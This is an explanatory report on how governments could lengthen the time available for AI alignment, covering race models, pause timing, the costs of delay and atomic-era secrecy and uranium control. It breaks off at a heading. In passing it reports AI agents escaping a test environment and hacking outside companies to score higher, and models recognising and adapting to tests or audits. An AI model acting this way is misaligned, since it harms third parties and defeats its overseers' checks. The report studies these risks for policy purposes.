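# How states could lengthen the time available for AI alignment: security policy, export controls and international agreements

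## Why alignment may need more time than a race allows

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Misalignment, the failure to do so, usually does little harm in a chatbot. It could do far more in a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct the system or switch it off. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable AI. If alignment research needs ten years and the competition leaves only three, researchers will need either more time or a way to work faster. Governments can try to gain time by guarding AI secrets, restricting chip sales and agreeing with one another to slow down, and they can try to speed up the research by funding it.

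Alignment is difficult partly because developers don't write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called the model weights, until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one can then set a particular goal in the weights by hand. Training rewards what a model does, regardless of why it does it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. Tests are of limited help because the newest systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt to it. None of this proves that a superintelligence would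 be dangerous, and researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

In this report, the frontier is the most capable AI existing at a given time, together with the work that produces stronger systems. Compute is the processing power developers use to train and run AI. They count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Automated AI research is AI doing the research that produces stronger AI. Weights matter for security as well as for alignment, because anyone who copies them has the model.

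### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google put the figure for its own new code at 75 percent in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The automation of research is more uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models). People still choose most of the problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios'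 *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Alignment has not kept up with AI capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at its tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

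Automated AI research could worsen the mismatch by compressing the most dangerous stretch of development into very little calendar time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months. Roughly the last three cover the second half of the capability scale and account for three quarters of the total danger. The model assumes that safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate. A year's accumulation cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been, while three months' accumulation cuts it only to about 77 percent. The model rests on assumptions that nobody has measured, several of them taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The steady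 rate is the most questionable, since AI may speed up safety research too.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Two rival developers, or two rival states, would each rather both hold back than both race, since racing endangers everyone. But each fears holding back alone, because the other would then take the lead and the danger would hardly fall. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and ask why an enforceable agreement is so hard to reach.

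Their answer depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit. When the danger is small, a firm prefers to go on whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to stop is worthless without penalties. When the danger is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does too. Doubt about the rival can still keep both racing until disaster comes, either because news of a stop travels too slowly or because each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. The two executives' words fit this second case better, although commentators usually call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. If the executives meant what they said, good evidence about what rivals are doing would help a lot by itself.

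*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to explain why a race reduces safety even when no one is reckless. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

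Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero where μ is at least *en*. The table applies this formula, and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, to the case μ = 1, in which a team can make up any deficit in skill by dropping its precautions.

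| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more rivals, more enmity and, to the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of capabilities. With more private information and a larger μ, however, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. The result about knowledge may not apply to inspections of data centres. Inspectors could show that a rival has stopped, not just that it is close behind, and teams in the model choose only once, so they cannot answer a rival's restraint with their own. When players can watch and respond, openness tends to help. Fudenberg and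 Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

The 2013 model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety work always slows development. Neither assumption has to hold for companies whose customers want reliable products. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for the general mechanism, since players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. But that finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game in which players risked only their own results, so it is weak evidence of how a laboratory would treat a risk to everybody.

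### Time from a lead and time from an agreement

A developer's lead is the number of months since it reached its nearest rival's current capability. Without anyone else's consent, the developer can use that lead for safety by pausing frontier development, moving its staff and compute to alignment, and resuming when the rival comes close. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

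But leads are short and can be used only once. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a long international halt, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Espionage could shorten that time, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to make any advantage short-lived.

An agreement under which everyone slows down can gain much more time. In Gan's model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses experts, and a shared limit on research extends this to 69 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent, an assumption of the model, to 4.1 percent. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, much of the benefit disappears. Its rivals slow only part of the way because a racing laboratory keeps the whole advantage of arriving early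 but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five strategies, Plans A to E, by the political will they need. In this framework, strong international cooperation gives about ten years, and a company's own lead gives two to nine months.

Agreements can also fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that one between the United States and China, if not enforced in other countries, would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, but notes that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. A developer that secretly kept training could take the lead while the others held back.

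### Must restraint come before research?

A government worried about misalignment may prefer to begin with a state-led alignment programme, meaning research that it funds, directs or houses. Such a programme requires no treaty and no concessions from companies. The main argument against starting there is that it adds effort but no time, because rivals keep advancing while the researchers work. The results also leak, so the government does not even gain a lead it could use. On this view, security policy (protecting weights and research secrets, and controlling chips) and agreements must come first for the research to be useful.

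Gan tests a rule that requires every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, but leaves it free to choose its speed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common limit. This result depends in large part on an assumption about the returns to safety research. In the model, half of the baseline learning about safety needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so five times the compute yields only about 1.6 times the learning. If the model assumed higher returns, the rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe further.

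The claim about leaks is weaker than it sounds, because if a rival copies a method that makes its AI safer, everybody gains, including the sponsor. Leaks do harm when they include model weights, or findings that also make AI more capable, and a programme that works on frontier models will hold both. That is a good reason to protect the programme from its first day, but not to postpone it. Gan finds that if all laboratories published all their capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Actual leaks are partial and late, and reach foreign rivals outside the arrangement, so no government should count on them to slow the race.

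A more basic objection is that good research can reduce the time alignment needs. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take six years at the present level of effort and the race leaves two. One of the six years consists of steps that have to follow one another, such as waiting for the result of one experiment before designing the next, while more people and compute can speed up the other five. Five times the effort then brings the total down to 1 + 5/5 = 2 years, and the programme succeeds without any agreement. But if three of the six years are sequential, even unlimited effort leaves three, one more than the race allows. Restraint is therefore not strictly a precondition for solving alignment in time, but it may be one in practice, depending on how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

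There is some evidence that AI could speed up alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Many alignment questions also have no score to improve. Anthropic also reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and adding more agents does not shorten that kind of step.

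Others hope to manage without a complete solution. Under the "bumpers" plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers would audit a model several times during training, look for the approximate cause of any misalignment, rewind the training and try again until the model appears well aligned. This could conceivably be done within months. But it depends on a capable model being unable to recognise the audits, and current models' tendency to recognise tests is a bad sign. Scher and colleagues think the research is so immature that a halt might have to last decades.

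Alignment research may also make restraint easier to achieve. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the threshold rises faster, the firms can sustain a careful pace under a wider range of conditions, presumably because they spend less time waiting for safety to catch up. But if the danger is low enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, because each firm races if it expects the other to. A government that funds alignment research makes an agreement more attractive to both sides, but it still has to negotiate one.

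## Estimating how much time is needed and when it is most useful

A government that wants to negotiate a slowdown or protect a national lead has to decide how much time to aim for. Nobody can give it a reliable figure, because researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment and how much work remains. Researchers can still ask how much time each political arrangement would provide and what research could be done in that time. They can also model how fast research reduces the danger, and estimate how long it would take to reduce it to a level the government would tolerate.

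### How much time political will can buy

The table sets out Greenblatt's four-plan framework in order of political will, with Plans A to D followed by a Plan E for a world that hardly tries. (The AI Futures Project later gave the name Plan A to its own scenario, which is a different thing.)

| Who acts | Time for safety work | What fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| Several governments, under strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety and a slow, controlled approach to superintelligence |
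| The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI |
| A small team inside a company that does not slow down | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI models on limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| Almost nobody | None | Raising political will |

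In a handoff, people let AI systems make the strategic decisions and do virtually all further research, including aligning their successors. A company with nine months therefore needs one generation of AI that is trustworthy and competent enough to find an alignment method that works for superintelligence, and does not need to find that method itself. With ten years, people could do far more of the work themselves and check the rest.

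Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent if almost nobody tries to prevent it. These are personal judgements, and time explains only part of the difference, because a world willing to wait ten years would also spend more on safety and give researchers more compute. Greenblatt advises people to concentrate on cases in which a company uses its own lead for safety work or only a small team cares about safety, largely because more ambitious arrangements are less likely. This advice concerns where extra effort counts most and doesn't imply that nine months is enough.

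The one to three years that Greenblatt expects a government to secure would also be hard to obtain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. A government would therefore have to lengthen its lead before it could use two or three years of it.

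### How fast research could reduce the danger

The economist's takeoff model, whose results on racing appeared above, contains a simple account of safety research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the stock of safety knowledge the symbol *S*. It starts at zero and grows with research. The hazard is the chance per month that people lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

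hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model, from 0 for AI that automates machine-learning engineering to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. *h* is the danger of having such a model in use, which accumulates each month. *k* is the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties, so it accumulates with progress. A pause removes the danger of moving to a stronger model but not the danger of the model already in use. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 of *S* halves the hazard.

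Each month adds 0.086 × *y* to *S*, where *y* depends on the share *s* of its compute that a developer gives to safety:

*y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%)

The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what developers gain from studying the models they have released. At the baseline share of 5 percent, *y* is 1, so a year adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to *S* and multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If the developer quadruples the share to 20 percent, the square root is 2 and *y* is 1.5, so learning is one and a half times as fast and a year's work leaves about 21 percent of later hazard. The table also applies the formula to larger shares. At 55 percent, the developer has stopped capability research and moved all of its compute to safety.

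| Share of compute for safety | Speed of learning | Hazard left after a year | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 36% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 21% | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 11% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 6% | 2.9 |

Estimating the time needed requires choosing an acceptable level of danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan sets a hazard ceiling of about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model on the scale would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone. Research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. This takes at least 17 months if all compute goes to safety throughout, and about 47 months at the baseline share.

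Both figures depend on how productive safety research is. If a month of research yields half as much protection as Gan supposes, the 17 months needed with all compute become 34, and the 47 months needed at the baseline share become 94. If it yields a tenth as much, they become 14 years and 39 years. So someone who expects alignment to take two years and someone who expects it to take decades could accept the same formula and disagree only about research productivity. They could also dispute the formula's assumption that steady work gradually reduces danger. If alignment depends on an insight that nobody has had yet, the danger might hardly fall for years and then fall a great deal.

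The productivity figure is based on judgement rather than measurement. Gan took two probabilities of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: 75 percent at full speed, and 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan then treated the cap as a twelve-month pause. The two probabilities correspond to total hazards of 1.39 and 0.51, so the year of research has to leave about 37 percent of the original hazard, or 36 percent after an allowance for the danger of waiting. The 36 percent figure is therefore derived from the AI Futures Project's opinion. Gan also assumes the 5 percent baseline, the square root and the share of learning that needs no compute, and says that the numbers are not estimates.

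Others estimate a much lower risk. Gan cites a group of forecasters, Samotsvety, who put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If developing AI at full speed carries a 10 percent risk, the same year of research lowers it to about 4 percent. That is a reduction of 6 percentage points, compared with 35 in Gan's main case, while the drawbacks of taking the extra year are just as large.

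### Stopping now or stopping near human ability

If governments can obtain only a fixed amount of time, they must decide when to use it. Scher and colleagues would halt AI advances now, and for decades if alignment takes that long. Their main reason is that alignment research is too immature, and the problem too hard, for anyone to count on solving it before superintelligence arrives. They would set a low limit on the scale of training, because nobody knows what scale produces a dangerous model and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, since AI might then go from human level to far beyond it within months. The hardest alignment problems may appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Waiting would also make a halt harder to enforce, because AI chips will spread and more countries will learn to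 make them.

The AI Futures Project would pause AI development much later. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the project's Plan A with five others, as saying that delay gives society "more time to prepare" and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. In Plan A, the United States and China slow down together from 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Greenblatt expects strong international cooperation to provide about the same amount of time, but under Plan A AI would keep improving for most of that period.

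The project's alignment roadmap, a set of rough working notes, explains why a developer might wait before stopping. Stronger models can do more of the safety research, so a month of work achieves more after a late stop than after an early one. Researchers would also be studying the kind of system that matters. If governments had stopped AI development in 2015 to make it safe, researchers would have spent years on designs that the transformer, the basis of today's language models, began to replace in 2017. Much of what they found might have been useless afterwards.

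Under the roadmap, a company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then keeps improving its models while getting as much safety work out of them as it can. It stops improving them once a model could take over both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy, and uses most of its lead to make the model trustworthy. It saves some of the lead because the AI that takes over will need time too. The roadmap allows for an earlier slowdown in some cases. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause earlier and still have enough time at the critical point. If rivals advance mainly by copying the leader's weights and methods, slowing down early shrinks the lead very little, because the rivals slow down too.

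The roadmap's advice is for a company with a lead of between one month and a year. According to the roadmap, even a company that followed it might well end up with a takeover by misaligned AI. A company that can pause only once, and briefly, has good reason to wait until a pause would be most productive. A government that could stop development for ten years has less reason to wait, because it could pause early and again later. The roadmap supports late pauses when time is scarce, but it gives much less guidance on how to use ample time.

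Gan quantifies the two arguments for waiting by inserting one twelve-month pause into the model's 18-month race. During the pause, all the compute from capability research goes to safety. Gan then varies how much more productive safety research is at the top of the scale than at the bottom, and how much early knowledge still applies at the top.

| Productivity of safety research at the top, relative to the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the top | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in risk if it begins at once | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month |
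|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

All falls are measured from a baseline of 75 percent. A late pause is clearly better only when stronger models help research and early findings also go out of date, and then by just three points. Losing half of the early knowledge causes a fall of about 15 points if the pause begins immediately. How well findings carry over to stronger models therefore matters more here than the exact date of the pause. Researchers could start measuring this today by testing old safety methods on new models.

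An early pause has a further advantage if chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year has four times as much. It can then follow the path it would have taken without the pause, using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, a year devoted entirely to safety, followed by this kind of development, reduces the risk to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Both figures assume that everything researchers learn from the first model still applies to the last.

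The model cannot settle the dispute, however, because neither side's preferred date falls within the period it covers. That period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and Scher and colleagues want to stop before then. It ends when AI surpasses top experts, roughly when Plan A would pause, and the model includes no danger after that point. Gan finds that late delay becomes more attractive if the danger continues, because the extra knowledge then protects throughout the later period.

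It does show how easily a pause could come too late, since the upper half of the capability scale takes only about three months at full speed. A pause at the baseline safety share, with full transfer of knowledge, does more harm than good if it starts at or after month 15.9 of the 18. By then the model in use is already dangerous, and little of the race remains in which new knowledge could reduce the risk. A government that relied on slightly optimistic tests could pause a few weeks too late and lose most of the benefit. This is a good reason to slow down well before a late pause, as the countries in Plan A do, so that an error of a few weeks matters less.

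The deeper disagreement is whether any AI is both capable enough to do the hard parts of alignment research and safe enough to use for it. People who want an immediate halt tend to think that any model able to do this work would already be too dangerous to trust with it. The AI Futures Project thinks there is probably a range of capability in which models can do the work and are still safe enough to use. Anthropic's April experiment does not settle this, because its problem had a clear score. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) to expect a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, findings from models below the shift may not hold for models above it. The AI Futures Project could take this as a reason to study models as close to the shift as possible, while Scher and colleagues could take it as a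 reason to stop well before reaching it.

### What waiting costs

The only drawback of delay considered so far is the danger from models already in use. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that people will die while waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the average person has 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, then launching it at once increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

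But that compares launching now with never launching. If research makes a launch safer each year, the best waiting time in Bostrom's basic model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay. The table works out a few cases.

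| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace, because fast research finishes quickly and very slow research is usually not worth waiting for. Bostrom concludes that most delays should be short. Yet the same formula gives a delay of a decade for someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk is 75 percent and falls by 64 percent a year, roughly as in Gan's calibration, it gives a little over three years. Bostrom's argument is a strong case against waiting for decades but a much weaker one for racing, unless the risk is already low or research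 barely reduces it.

Following the formula also means accepting a great deal of danger. Whenever waiting is optimal under the formula, the risk that remains at launch depends only on the speed of research. At 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19 percent chance that everyone dies, because further waiting would take more years of life from people alive today than it would save them. Many readers will reject that, and they can do so without disputing the arithmetic, because Bostrom counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should wait far longer, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this could justify very long delays. In an online note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries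 about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The harm from delay also varies. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a long wait much less harmful, and the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave people free to use existing AI and build specialised systems. But weaker AI might help someone make a biological weapon or start a war before there is a superintelligence that could prevent it. The old and the ill also lose more from delay than the young and healthy, who have time to wait for better odds of a safe outcome.

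In a more detailed model by Bostrom, safety research proceeds at a moderate speed until researchers have a system with general human-level ability. It is then very fast for the first weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and progressively slower after that. The best plan in this model is often to reach that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The AI Futures Project agrees that time is most useful at that stage, but not that developers should hurry to reach it. Bostrom assumes the burst of fast progress. In Gan's comparison, a threefold rise in productivity was not enough by itself to favour a late pause, so Bostrom's advice depends on a larger or more sudden gain that nobody has yet observed.

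Extra time also does little good if safety research makes no progress in it. Gan finds that, in that case, a rule limiting research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model and gets no protection in return. A rule that makes companies do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the very start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That helps only if a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, which is doubtful.

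In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about accumulated compute. It warns that by the 2030s a single secret project might go from human-level AI to superintelligence within a week, and that fear of this would tempt each side to move first. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. Forethought considers this added danger minor for someone who thinks the present race will almost certainly end in extinction, but for someone who thinks the race would probably turn out well, it could outweigh all the benefits of the extra years of research. Governments could limit the danger by building fewer chips during a slowdown, but alignment researchers would then have less compute for experiments and for safer, less efficient ways of building AI.

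## What atomic secrecy, ore control and the Baruch Plan achieved, 1939 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for governments trying to gain a few extra years for AI alignment. Between 1939 and 1949, physicists in the United States withheld their results, the American government built the bomb in secret with British and Canadian help, and the allies bought up uranium to keep it from other countries. The United States then offered, in the Baruch Plan, to put the whole technology under international control. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years.

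### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. By 1935 he wanted physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, an idea that colleagues in Britain found alien to science. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces the rest of his campaign through letters and interviews. When news arrived in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered remote and Szilard by assuming that it was real.

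A chain reaction was possible only if each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were running the experiment needed to find out, one at Columbia and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had arrived when the French group published its finding in March that fission releases neutrons.

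Szilard and a few friends then drew up a better scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Columbia held back its own papers, two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the scheme would work.

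Joliot called the proposal "very reasonable" but turned it down. The French doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, and an American press release had just wrongly credited their discovery to a group in Washington. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but much of the refusal came from the doubt about rivals that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

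Secrecy worked a year later. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly withheld the figure. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many, and spent the war trying to get enough of a rare form of hydrogen instead. At Princeton, Louis Turner held back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he did not realise it. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send all papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject without government help. France was collapsing, and people who had refused secrecy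 in 1939 now felt that they were almost at war.

The censorship protected some valuable facts, but it couldn't hide the possibility of a bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two Soviet physicists used a paper Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain to work out in 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for an explosion. In 1942 another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, inferred from the absence of fission papers in Western journals that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and he warned Stalin.

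### Pooling the work and buying the ore

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) to avoid building the same large plants twice. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it. The United States would carry the burden of production, and its president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could have after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian allocated scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange information freely, but the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing details of how large plants were designed and operated.

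A year later, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to negotiate international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr, who had urged them to approach the Soviet Union. But Moscow had possessed a British report on the feasibility of a bomb since October 1941. Pooling the work had brought talented people to the American project, but the British team also included Klaus Fuchs, who later gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb.

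In 1944 the two governments also set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, led the effort. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), the project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress. The Trust secured the output of the richest mine, in the Belgian Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. In a secret December letter, Groves (1945) set out how much the Trust's group of countries controlled.

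| Supply | Share controlled |
|---|---|
| Uranium output of the countries then producing it | 97% |
| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits suitable for early development | 60% |
| Large, low-grade uranium deposits usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% |
| Thorium | About 65% |

The 35 percent figure was a better guide to what would happen than the 97 percent that people usually quote. Groves thought the Soviet Union could probably use its poor ores only if it ignored the cost completely, and Stalin did ignore it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) notes that Soviet engineers often had to work with ore containing only 1 to 2 percent uranium, while the Americans had ore containing 50 percent or more. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

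The delay caused by the ore shortage is harder to estimate. In 1945 Soviet scientists searching Germany found about 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, roughly what Groves considered the minimum working stock for an atomic project. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from territory about to pass to Soviet control. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947 and was two years late, but ore explains only part of the delay, since the first plutonium-producing reactor had to shut down for a year. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium, which had seemed rare mainly because few people had looked for it.

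The Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, according to the best estimates in *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book. Spying therefore saved roughly one and a half to three years, but only because Soviet physicists were good enough to use what they received. German specialists also helped, especially with uranium enrichment, although Oleynikov concludes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without them.

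### The offer of international control

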